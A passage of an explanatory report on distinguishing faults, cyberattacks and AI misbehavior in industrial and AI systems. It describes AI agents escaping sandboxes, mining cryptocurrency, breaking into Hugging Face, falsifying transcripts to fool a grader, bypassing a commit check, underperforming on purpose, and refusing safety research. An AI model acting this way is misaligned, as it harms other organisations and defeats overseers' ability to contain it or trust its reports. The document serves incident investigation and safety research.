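STPA can treat an AI system as one more controller. The chiller plant has something close to an AI controller in an outside contractor's software, which uses predictive analytics to recommend efficient operating points. Khan and Madnick include this software in their diagram but analyze only the loop that controls cooling capacity.

In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which developers try to keep control of an AI agent that may be working against them. Mylius listed unsafe control actions, explored how some of them could arise, and concluded that the method can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Mylius analyzed a software scenario on paper and did not test an agent that runs machinery.

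For the agent that runs the town's pump, one unsafe control action would be failing to stop the pump when the water reaches 3 meters. Analysts used to PLCs would probably list the jammed float and the forged reading as causes. They could easily leave out misalignment, because a PLC has no goals of its own that could conflict with its owner's. They would have to add it to the list deliberately, next to the misunderstood goal, the hidden instruction and the backdoor.

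### Possible causes and the actual one

Even a complete list would not identify the cause of a particular overflow. These methods are used before an incident, and they combine accidents with attacks by setting aside the difference between them for as long as possible. *SAFE and Secure* presents another joint method that does this explicitly, by separating an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause. Knowing the effect is often enough for a designer who wants to prevent the harm, but an investigator has to trace it back to the cause.

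If a compressor at the chiller plant failed after running at a critical speed, investigators following the study would examine the frequency converter, the contractor's laptop and the operator's training. They could compare the converter's list of critical speeds with the printed copy in the control room, but a difference would not show whether an intruder or an engineer had changed the setting.

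## Telling faults from attacks in plant data

An anomaly detector is software that learns how a plant's readings normally behave and raises an alarm when they depart from that. The alarm means something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou, 2020), an opinion paper on industrial control systems, illustrates the problem with pressure readings from a small water network built for research. One sensor recorded a leak that was part of a staged attack, another recorded a similar leak from a fault, and a statistical detector could not tell them apart.

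Ahmed and colleagues also interviewed 19 people, including researchers at test plants, security experts and engineers from steel and water plants. Eighteen had no measures for telling an attack from a fault, or knew of no algorithm that did so even fairly reliably. If a detector only raises an alarm, staff have to guess which it is, and they respond to the two very differently. They usually deal with a suspected fault by keeping the process running while maintenance staff investigate, or by switching to spare equipment, but they may shut the plant down for hours if they suspect an attack.

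Ahmed and colleagues argue that better anomaly detection alone will not separate faults from attacks. Detectors measure the effects of an event, which can be the same for both. Designers can't list every possible fault and attack in advance, so they model normal behavior and flag any departure from it. Few methods combine evidence from the physical process with evidence from the computer network, where a forged message might leave a trace.

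They suggest several differences that a better method might use. They argue that faults tend to be sudden and random, while attackers plan ahead and stay longer to do more damage. An attacker may also have to tamper with several devices at once. If a tank's inlet valve fails, the flow reading changes too, but a broken flow sensor has no effect on the valve. Someone who forges the flow reading must also forge the valve's reported state to keep the two consistent. These hypotheses are untested, and the one about timing has exceptions. Sensors can drift slowly out of calibration, and Stuxnet's speed attack began with a 15-minute burst.

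### A test based on direction

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, work out when readings contain enough information to separate a fault from an attack on a plant's commands. They model the plant as

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + \eta$$

Here $x$ is a list of the quantities that describe the plant, such as the levels in two tanks, and $\dot{x}$ is how fast they are changing. $A$ describes how the plant behaves when left alone, $u$ is the controller's commands, and $B$ describes how strongly each command affects each quantity. The unknown input, $\eta$, is anything else that affects the plant.

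An attacker who tampers with the commands adds an amount $\alpha$ to them, so $\eta = B\alpha$. This attacker can push the plant only in directions that normal commands could push it. A fault of size $f$ gives $\eta = Ef$, where $E$ describes how strongly that fault pushes each quantity. Engineers can get $E$ from a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic study of how parts fail and what happens as a result.

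The method first estimates the unknown input. It runs a copy of the plant model with the same commands and keeps correcting the copy until it matches the measured state. The correction needed to hold the two together, after some smoothing, is the estimate $\hat\eta$. The method then calculates

$$M(\hat\eta) = \left\| \left(I - B(B^TB)^{-1}B^T\right)\hat\eta \right\| - \left\| \left(I - E(E^TE)^{-1}E^T\right)\hat\eta \right\|$$

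where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $\hat\eta$ unchanged. The first term is the distance between the estimate and the nearest push that an attack could produce, and the second is the distance to the nearest push that a fault could produce. A negative $M$ means an attack and a positive $M$ means a fault. If $M$ is zero, the method can't tell.

In Roy and Dey's example, the plant has two measured quantities. A command pushes them in the ratio 3 to 2, and the fault pushes them 2 to 5. An unknown push of (2, 5) could come entirely from the fault and is 3.05 away from anything an attack could produce, so $M$ is 3.05. An attack could produce a push of (3, 2) exactly, and $M$ is then −2.04.

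Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack, and the test classified both correctly. The fault grew slowly, and $M$ became positive after about 0.2 seconds, the time the estimate needed to become accurate. The slow growth did not matter because the test depends on the direction of the push, not its speed. In the attack, the adversary replaced the controller's changing command with a constant one that drove both quantities to 1, and $M$ was negative.

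### When the readings cannot settle it

If a fault and an attack produce the same unknown input, the plant behaves identically and every sensor gives the same readings, so no analysis of those readings can identify the cause. Roy and Dey call an attack designed to imitate a fault in this way a fault-mimicking attack and give the formula $\alpha = B^{\dagger}Ef$, in which $B^{\dagger}$ converts a desired push on the plant into the command that comes closest to producing it. The imitation is exact only if commands can push the plant in the same direction as the fault. Commands can't do this in their example because none of them changes the 3-to-2 ratio.

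Many faults are much easier to imitate. Blocking the command to run a pump has the same effect on the water as the pump losing power. Faults in the town's water tank are even easier to imitate, because the tank has only one measured level and any disturbance can only raise or lower it. An attacker can imitate a leak there just by making the pump run less.

The method also assumes that engineers have an accurate model of the plant and can measure every quantity in it, that a fault and an attack never happen together, and that nobody tampers with the sensors. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because an attacker who can change commands can often change sensor readings too. Stuxnet did this by replaying old readings.

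In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who change both the sensor readings and the commands. Their framework has one detector next to the controller and another next to the plant. The controller-side detector checks whether the incoming readings fit the commands the controller sent. The plant-side detector runs a copy of the controller on the plant's true readings and checks whether the incoming commands match the copy's.

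After a fault, the readings look wrong, but the controller still responds to them according to its rules, so only the controller-side detector reacts. A stealthy attacker forges readings that fit the commands, so the controller-side detector does not react. But the commands that reach the plant no longer fit its true state, so the plant-side detector does.

In simulations of a drone, the method worked for a fault, for stealthy attacks, and for a fault combined with one type of stealthy attack. But when a fault happened during a replay attack, only the plant-side detector reacted, and the fault went unnoticed. The method also requires a good model of the controller, and the plant-side detector must receive true readings before anyone can alter them.

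### Following a reading through the software

Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis*, study distributed energy resources, the solar panels, household batteries and electric cars that a utility coordinates with management software. Faults in solar equipment can go undetected. In weak sunlight, for example, a short circuit between two lines may carry too little current to blow a fuse. An owner who had no warning of a fault may suspect an attack when the equipment later fails.

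The method combines physical measurements with records from the network and the management software. It connects them using taint analysis, which traces the parts of a program that a piece of untrusted data can affect. If a program reads a number from outside and stores it as $x$, then $x$ is tainted. If the program then copies $x$ to $z$, $z$ is tainted too, and so is anything it calculates from $z$. A constant written into the code is not tainted. An analyst can follow the taint to the program's output to find out whether the outside number could have influenced a command to a battery.

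Ordinary forward taint analysis requires the analyst to know where the bad data entered, which is usually missing from an incident report. Ahsan and colleagues instead start in the middle, with the program variables that hold the measurements mentioned in the report, such as the measured power of one device. They trace backward to the points where data came in and forward to the message the program sends to the equipment. This produces a graph of connected variables and functions, which the method pruned from 57 nodes to 41 in their example.

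Each measurement should appear in the field device's own data, in the network packet that carried it, and in the management program's log. The method checks whether these records agree and compares the value with a histogram of past normal values. It also checks the variables inside the program. An unusual reading should make the values calculated from it unusual to a matching degree, and a value that deviates in some other way suggests that something changed it inside the program. The matched patterns point to one of three causes:

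- **A fault.** All the records agree on an abnormal reading, and the program's calculations follow from it.
- **False data injection.** The packet differs from the field device's data, so someone probably changed the reading on the way.
- **Memory corruption.** A value changes unexpectedly inside the program because an attacker has overwritten part of its memory.

Algorithms build and prune the graph and match the patterns, but a human analyst decides which paths are relevant and draws the final conclusion.

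### Five test cases

Ahsan and colleagues applied the method to the code of a public management program. They used real records of normal values, but the incidents were made up. The readings in the table show the magnitude of an electrical measurement.

| True cause | Field device | Packet and program log | Inside the program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1,972,302, far outside the normal range | The same | As expected | Fault |
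| False data injection | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | As expected | False data injection |
| Memory corruption affecting reactive power | Normal | Normal | Unexpected change | Memory corruption |
| Memory corruption affecting active power | 1,243,590, somewhat unusual | The same | Unexpected change | Memory corruption |
| Fault, followed by tampering with a packet | 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | As expected | False data injection (wrong) |

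The attack on active power best shows why it helps to look inside the program. The records agreed on an unusual reading, as they did for the fault in the top row, and only the unexpected power value later in the program revealed the attack.

In the last case, a real fault produced the same extreme reading as in the top row, and an attacker then lowered the figure in the network packet by about 4 percent. The fault pattern requires all the records to agree, so the case no longer fit it. The difference between the field device and the packet fit the pattern for injected data instead, and the analyst blamed an attack.

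That verdict is right that someone tampered with the packet, but the tampering did not cause the failure. Staff who acted on the verdict might leave the faulty equipment in place. The field device's reading was still evidence of a fault, since it was far outside the normal range. The method missed it because each reading can match only one of these patterns. Roy and Dey avoid this problem only by assuming that faults and attacks never happen together.

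The opposite error, mistaking an attack for a fault, also seems possible, though Ahsan and colleagues don't test it. The method recognizes injected data when records disagree. If an attacker falsified the reading at the field device, all the records would agree on an abnormal value, and the method would classify it as a fault.

### Physical laws, measurements and logs

Methods based on physical laws, like Roy and Dey's, need no examples of past attacks. They can also show in advance which faults and attacks nobody could use the readings to tell apart. But they depend on an accurate model of the plant, and Ahsan and colleagues rate them the least able to cope with noisy signals.

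Other methods learn from measurements alone. Rodríguez-Ramos, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Condition Monitoring with Novel Event Detection and Incremental Learning*, trained a neural network on readings labeled as normal operation, faults or attacks. The network reached 99 percent accuracy on a benchmark process with two tanks. If readings resemble nothing in the training data, the system sets them aside for an expert to decide whether a fault or an attack caused them.

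Ahsan and colleagues add that such methods have too little data on rare events and that their results are hard to explain. A plant's protection against faults can also hide useful data. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* tested this on data from a simulated chemical process. Masking small anomalies, as fault-tolerant systems do, kept the process stable but significantly reduced the share of attacks the detector found.

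Adding computer logs should help most when an attack has the same physical effect as a fault, because a forged message may still leave a trace in the network. Ahsan and colleagues rate their own method as highly robust to noise and fully explainable, but their five invented cases can't establish this. They also acknowledge that noise could lead to wrong matches. They report no accuracy figures but plan to develop a benchmark with an industry partner.

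Rashid, Hira and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of combined evidence in *Stop Early, Stay Simple*, using two public power-grid datasets. They scored each method with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare types of event the same weight as common ones. On data from a digital substation, the best method scored 0.93, and a classifier that used only network traffic scored 0.87. Network traffic had an advantage, however, because the labels for network attacks came from the packets themselves.

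On the other dataset, which includes computer logs and measurements from four relays, no method scored above 0.45. A classifier that used three of the relays scored 0.439, and adding the fourth relay and the logs raised this only to 0.440. The injected data in this set is designed to imitate real faults, but Rashid and colleagues did not establish how much of the poor result this explains.

Rashid and colleagues also tested software that chooses which source of evidence to read next and when to stop. On the substation data, blanking out the first source cut the software's score from 0.77 to 0.40. On the other dataset, random noise in the first source made the software stop sooner. An attacker who could forge that source might therefore end the diagnosis before the software read the evidence of the attack.

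### Tests without real incidents

Real attacks on plants are rare, so researchers have few examples to learn from. Roy and Dey, and Xue and colleagues, used simulations. Ahsan and colleagues wrote their own sequences of events, and Rodríguez-Ramos and colleagues used a two-tank process. In these tests, researchers know the true cause because they chose it. But at the smaller Polish heat plant, investigators needed more than three months to confirm an attack.

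Mistaken diagnoses could also enter the training data. The system that Rodríguez-Ramos and colleagues designed stores each new event under the expert's label and then retrains the classifier. If Petro Rabigh had used such a system in June 2017, the first Triton shutdown might have been stored as a mechanical fault, and the classifier would have learned to classify similar shutdowns the same way.

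### No class for an AI controller's own decision

These studies sort events into faults and attacks, sometimes with several types of each. None has a class for an AI controller that works as built and hasn't been tampered with but still chooses a harmful action. *Power Interpretable Causal ODE Networks* (2026), which classifies anomalies in power systems, puts both malicious interventions and hidden faults in one class, "cyber anomaly".

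Suppose the AI agent that runs the town's pump decides to overfill the tank because it misunderstood its goal or ignored the limit. Roy and Dey's method would already have accounted for the agent's command, so the unknown input would be zero and there would be nothing to classify. In the dual detection method, the plant-side copy of the agent would probably make the same decision, and neither detector would react. If the copy decided differently, as a language model can from one run to the next, Xue and colleagues' method would report an attack. With Ahsan and colleagues' method, a command that did not follow from the readings in the expected way could look like memory corruption. The same decision could be treated as normal operation or as an attack, depending on the method.

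Adding a third class for misaligned AI would not be enough. A classifier needs examples, and there are no documented cases of a misaligned AI controller in a plant. Measurements alone also couldn't distinguish a misaligned agent from one that followed a hidden instruction.

Some work from 2025 and 2026 includes the AI's own behavior among the possible causes but does not diagnose incidents from plant data. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists a misaligned AI system that selectively avoids controls as one way people could lose control of it.

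The closest exceptions concern software agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) separates harm that a malicious operator intends from unintended harm, which can come from the agent itself, an operator's mistake, or outside content such as a prompt injection. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes similar distinctions using the example of an agent whose task is to download invoices. It attributes the failure to a corrupted objective if a hidden instruction becomes the agent's plan, and to "scope overreach" if the agent exports extra files because it interprets its task too broadly, with no clear sign of an attacker.

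*AgentAudit* (2026) comes closest to a diagnostic tool. It attributes an agent's failure to causes such as weak alignment, hallucination, a broken tool or an active attack. It can report several causes at once, with a level of confidence, so it could in principle handle a mixed case like the one that misled Ahsan and colleagues' method. But it depends on checks of the agent's instructions, planning, memory and use of tools, none of which appear in a plant's record of pressures and flows.

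## AI agents first taken for intruders

At least two companies have investigated apparent break-ins and found that AI agents were responsible. In late 2025, engineers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, suspected an outside attacker when one of their own agents set off firewall alarms. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported an unknown intruder to law enforcement. The intruder turned out to be several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing. None of them ran an industrial plant, but investigators had detailed records of the agents' actions.

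### ROME and the firewall alarms

Alibaba's agent, ROME, is a language model that carries out multi-step software tasks by using tools and running code. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent worked on tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and the training system scored each attempt.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' technical report, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. The traffic included attempts to reach the company's internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident, caused either by misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or by an outsider breaking in. Both guesses were reasonable, and criminals often break into servers to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

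But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had issued the commands that led to the traffic.

In one case, the agent connected an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address in a way that can let someone at the other end get past a firewall. It also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The task prompts had not asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

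### Could someone have steered ROME?

The match in timing is good evidence that the traffic came from the agent's own sessions. A separate intruder would have had to be active during the same episodes by coincidence, run after run. But the timing doesn't explain why the agent issued the commands. A hidden instruction in a file it had read, or a backdoor from poisoned training data, would produce the same match.

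The developers' main evidence against manipulation is that no task prompt mentioned mining or outside connections. But ROME also read files and tool results as it worked, and much of its training material came from the public internet. The developers collected code from about a million GitHub repositories and built practice tasks from public repositories and developer forums. An outsider could have planted an instruction in any of these sources. The developers describe no check of what the agent had read before it began mining, and no test for a backdoor.

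After the incident, the researchers built training tasks with attacks hidden in prompts, code repositories and tool descriptions to teach the model to resist them. They may also have checked the original episodes for such attacks, but their account doesn't mention it.

The developers identify neither the outside address nor the account that mining would normally pay into. If either had been traced to a known criminal group, manipulation would have been a much more likely explanation. The developers also don't list the tasks on which the violations occurred. That list could have helped, because a learned habit would probably show up across unrelated tasks, while a planted file would cause trouble only where the agent read it.

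ROME probably misbehaved by itself, since nothing published points to an outsider and OpenAI's agents later broke out of their sandboxes with no outsider involved. But the evidence that the agent sent the traffic is much stronger than the evidence that nobody induced it to. It is also unclear whether this was a mistake or misalignment. The developers call the behavior an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that mining served some further goal, but they don't say what that goal was or quote any of the agent's reasoning.

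### Hugging Face: an attacker nobody could name

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an intruder who got in through a malicious dataset. A company server processed the dataset, which let the intruder run code there, collect passwords and move into other internal systems over a weekend. The company discovered the break-in partly through a language model that sorts its security alerts.

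The log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the work because they did not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

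Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had conducted the whole attack from many short-lived sandboxes. It did not know which model the agents used, but considered both a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely available model that had none. In either case, someone would have had to direct the model to attack the target. The company did not raise the possibility that the agents had escaped from a developer's test. It did notice that the attacker's software seemed to be based on a security research tool, which in hindsight was an accurate clue to their origin.

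### Three alarms at OpenAI

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can break into a program by using a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training had been using this store since May to leave notes for one another, and some had reached the internet through it by May 26.

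On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' heavy use of the store brought it down. On July 5, another alert led responders to an administrator account that nobody had authorized. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' passwords, closed the hole the agents had used and started a fresh copy. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

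Unlike the engineers at Petro Rabigh, who had looked for the wrong cause, OpenAI's responders correctly identified these agents as the source both times. They still underestimated the activity, which may have looked less serious because they knew its source. An outsider who scanned the network and set up an administrator account would probably have caused more alarm. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board or realize how significant the agents' communication was, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

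On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, a third alert reported unusual activity by accounts connected to the package store. Responders linked this to ExploitGym as well and began stopping the runs within hours, but they still saw no connection to Hugging Face.

### How the two investigations met

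The connection came through an account at an outside storage service that OpenAI does not name. Responders found that the agents had stored files and stolen passwords there. On July 20, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package store.

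The credentials alone would have been weak evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The agents had found some Hugging Face passwords on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too, and the password for the storage account had also leaked publicly. The hostname was stronger evidence, because an unrelated intruder would have had no obvious reason to send traffic through a store that OpenAI ran for its own agents.

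Even so, a hostname doesn't show who is controlling the machine. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have attacked Hugging Face from there and left the same three traces. OpenAI could rule this out because it had records of the agents finding, sharing and using the passwords. Hugging Face had no access to those records, and before July 20 OpenAI had no reason to search them for an attack on another company.

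The same event was a compromise from Hugging Face's point of view and accidental misbehavior from OpenAI's, as with the factory agent that logs in to a town's waterworks.

### Speed and autonomy as evidence

Hugging Face was right that its attacker was autonomous and worked at machine speed, but neither fact showed whether anyone had intended the attack. Criminals can direct AI agents to attack a target, and OpenAI expects hostile groups to use large collectives of them. A developer's agents can do the same without being told to. An investigator who sees thousands of rapid, coordinated actions can therefore infer that AI was probably involved, but not that an outside attacker was using it.

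According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded private data from CyberGym, another test of hacking ability. This was a better clue that the intruders were AI agents, because a criminal has less use for such data than an agent trying to pass a similar test. But the agents also took source code and cloud passwords, as an ordinary thief would.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards to communicate without authorization, and cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behavior during cybersecurity testing.

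### Why the agents attacked

METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, ran its investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and from more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

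The trouble started with unsolvable tasks. To pass, an agent had to exploit the specified flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

One agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on July 8. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out what the flags must be without breaking into anything, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject flags they had deduced, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read transcripts,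 so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The transcripts contain strong evidence of misalignment. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and many recognized that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another concluded that the uploaded datasets were malicious and decided not to take part. But ethical doubts rarely stopped an agent. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

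Much of METR's evidence bears on whether outsiders manipulated the agents, although this was not among the seven questions it had agreed to investigate. The transcripts show the first agent getting stuck, probing the package store and working out that it could ask others for help. METR also tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, so an outsider posing as an agent could account for little of it.

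Once on the board, agents gave one another assignments, and METR thinks some agents may have taken these for instructions. One coordinating agent directed hundreds of others. This resembles prompt injection, except that another of OpenAI's agents wrote the orders. An investigator who read only one transcript might have attributed the orders to an attacker.

The agents also had trouble identifying one another. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had adopted digital signatures to prove who wrote a message, though METR found one that acted on a signature without verifying it. Agents could also misread the cause of an event. When access to some systems disappeared on July 13, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

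### Falsified transcripts

The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. At first they could only add false text to the result of a command. By July 11, some had taken over part of the system that carried out their commands, so the transcript could show one command while a different one ran.

METR found clear evidence of falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, and thinks the true share is somewhat higher. The examples were small and obvious tests, such as a transcript that showed "SPOOFTEST" where a command should have printed "REAL". Agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception, so an investigator could tell roughly where a transcript stopped being reliable. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

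According to OpenAI's report, which METR had not seen before publication, none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the transcripts METR examined came from OpenAI and contained the false results. OpenAI may have meant that no agent had altered a log after it was written, and METR didn't find a successful case of that either. But a log can accurately record a result that was false when it arrived, just as the data log at the water tank would record a forged level. METR's description is more useful to an investigator trying to learn what an agent did.

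The agents' written reasoning was more reliable than the record of their commands. Agents showed little interest in hiding it and often wrote openly about deceiving the grader. After the "SPOOFTEST" result, the agent noted that the trick had worked. METR isn't sure why the agents expected a grader to read their commands but not their reasoning. An agent that expected investigators to read both would have more reason to be careful about what it wrote in its reasoning.

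Some agents also tried to erase evidence that they had seen a flag too early. A few tried to make their sandbox restart, which would have deleted recent activity from the transcript. METR saw no sign that they succeeded, but a successful deletion might not have left any trace.

### How far the inquiry can be trusted

Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). METR therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned this dependence could weaken the investigation.

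The analysis agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart and inventing differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, the analysis agent did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but the model had also taken part in the attack, and METR was not confident that it would have caught any lies. The researchers checked samples by hand, and thought they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

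METR's records were also incomplete. It estimates that they covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the researchers reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. At Alibaba, by contrast, precise times had been the main evidence.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to systems that ran the package store. The agents could have deleted or changed messages before then. METR thinks it is unlikely that they did, partly because they had little reason to.

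An AI classified the agents' motives, so the number with any particular motive could be well off. The evidence is much stronger for the main finding, that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion, because the transcripts, the message board and Hugging Face's own investigation all support it.

### OpenAI's terms of access

OpenAI set the investigation's dates as June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' earlier behavior in training and their later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also excluded how well OpenAI had responded. METR could request data but not retrieve it directly, and it could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning.

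In an online discussion of the report, a critic accused OpenAI, not METR, of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. Someone also called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, by law if necessary.

METR had addressed part of this objection in the report. It wrote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. It also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

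The criticism is strongest on scope. An investigator who can't examine the training or the company's response can establish what the agents did, but has to leave much of the explanation to the company. There is less reason to think OpenAI dictated the findings. The report describes the falsified transcripts in detail, although they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice with more data after they pointed out gaps.

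According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases of agents from large AI companies doing what their users did not want, escaping from tests or making up results. In future, it wants independent researchers to have broader access, so that they can lead or review investigations of the worst cases, run the models involved and analyze their training data.

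## Investigating why a model misbehaved

Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits before they attacked it, so METR could show that they knowingly broke their instructions. Alibaba's developers established that ROME had mined cryptocurrency but explained little about why. Model forensics is meant to supply such explanations by investigating why a model took a harmful action. So far, researchers have used it mainly to tell mistakes from misalignment.

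*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper also titled *Model Forensics*, describes a procedure in which researchers read the model's written reasoning and list the explanations it suggests. They then change the model's instructions or surroundings, run the task again, and check whether the behavior changes as each explanation predicts. Nobody has verified answers about why a model did something, so the researchers looked for independent experiments that supported the same explanation. They applied the procedure to six simulated tasks in which models behaved in worrying ways.

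### The blocked commit

One of the models was Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the essay that accompanies the paper, describes the simplest experiments. Kimi had to install an automatic error check in a software library, add a small file, and commit the file (save it to the project's permanent record). The library was already full of errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 percent of runs.

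Kimi's reasoning often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". If laziness was the cause, Kimi should cheat less when there was less to fix, and its rate of cheating did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. Kimi might instead have mistakenly thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. In that case, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when the researchers put the question in the third person, but it never did.

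These results suggest that Kimi took the shortcut on purpose, but not that it knew the user would object. To test whether it knew, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would catch the workaround. If Kimi were trying to hide the workaround, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing the errors, but it didn't.

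The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they "could easily be wrong". Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

The last possibility is a serious weakness, because people often break rules knowingly without hiding it. Kimi also sometimes wrote that its approach was "more proper than the user's", which suggests it had noticed that the user wanted something else. That is some evidence of misalignment in the strict sense, even without an attempt to hide the behavior.

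### Several causes at once

In related work at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Aditya and Gerson studied a case with a more complicated explanation. They asked a later model, Kimi K2.5, to improve a fundraising email for a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content.

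Removing only the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change. Reducing it to about 3 percent required removing several motives together. The recipient also mattered. Kimi gave the warning in 88 percent of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 23 percent when it was going to a regulator and 11 percent when it was going to landlords. If ethics had been the only motive, Kimi should have warned the regulator at least as often as the board.

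Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate of misbehavior once several other motives had been removed. An investigator who tests one cause at a time could therefore dismiss a cause that matters.

DeepSeek R1's behavior in two tasks had stranger explanations. In one, Aditya and Gerson found that R1 was deceptive in order to stay consistent with earlier behavior that the researchers had made up and attributed to it. None of the other models they studied did this. A forged entry in an AI controller's history might similarly affect its later actions, even if the entry contains no instruction.

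In the other task, R1 deliberately did badly on a math test. It had read a document about what would happen to a model that scored too well, and often took the document as an instruction to underperform. *Model Incrimination* also reports that only the most advanced models are strategic when they cheat for a higher score.

### Alarming behavior with innocent causes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which worrying behavior turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, testers planted text in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model made up results because it thought the text was a prompt injection. It was right about the tampering, but no attacker was involved.

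A second case may have had a similar cause. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research, such as work on making AI systems less inclined to preserve themselves. The refusals looked like self-interest. Anthropic investigated similar refusals in a later model and found that the model may have mistaken the requests for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules.

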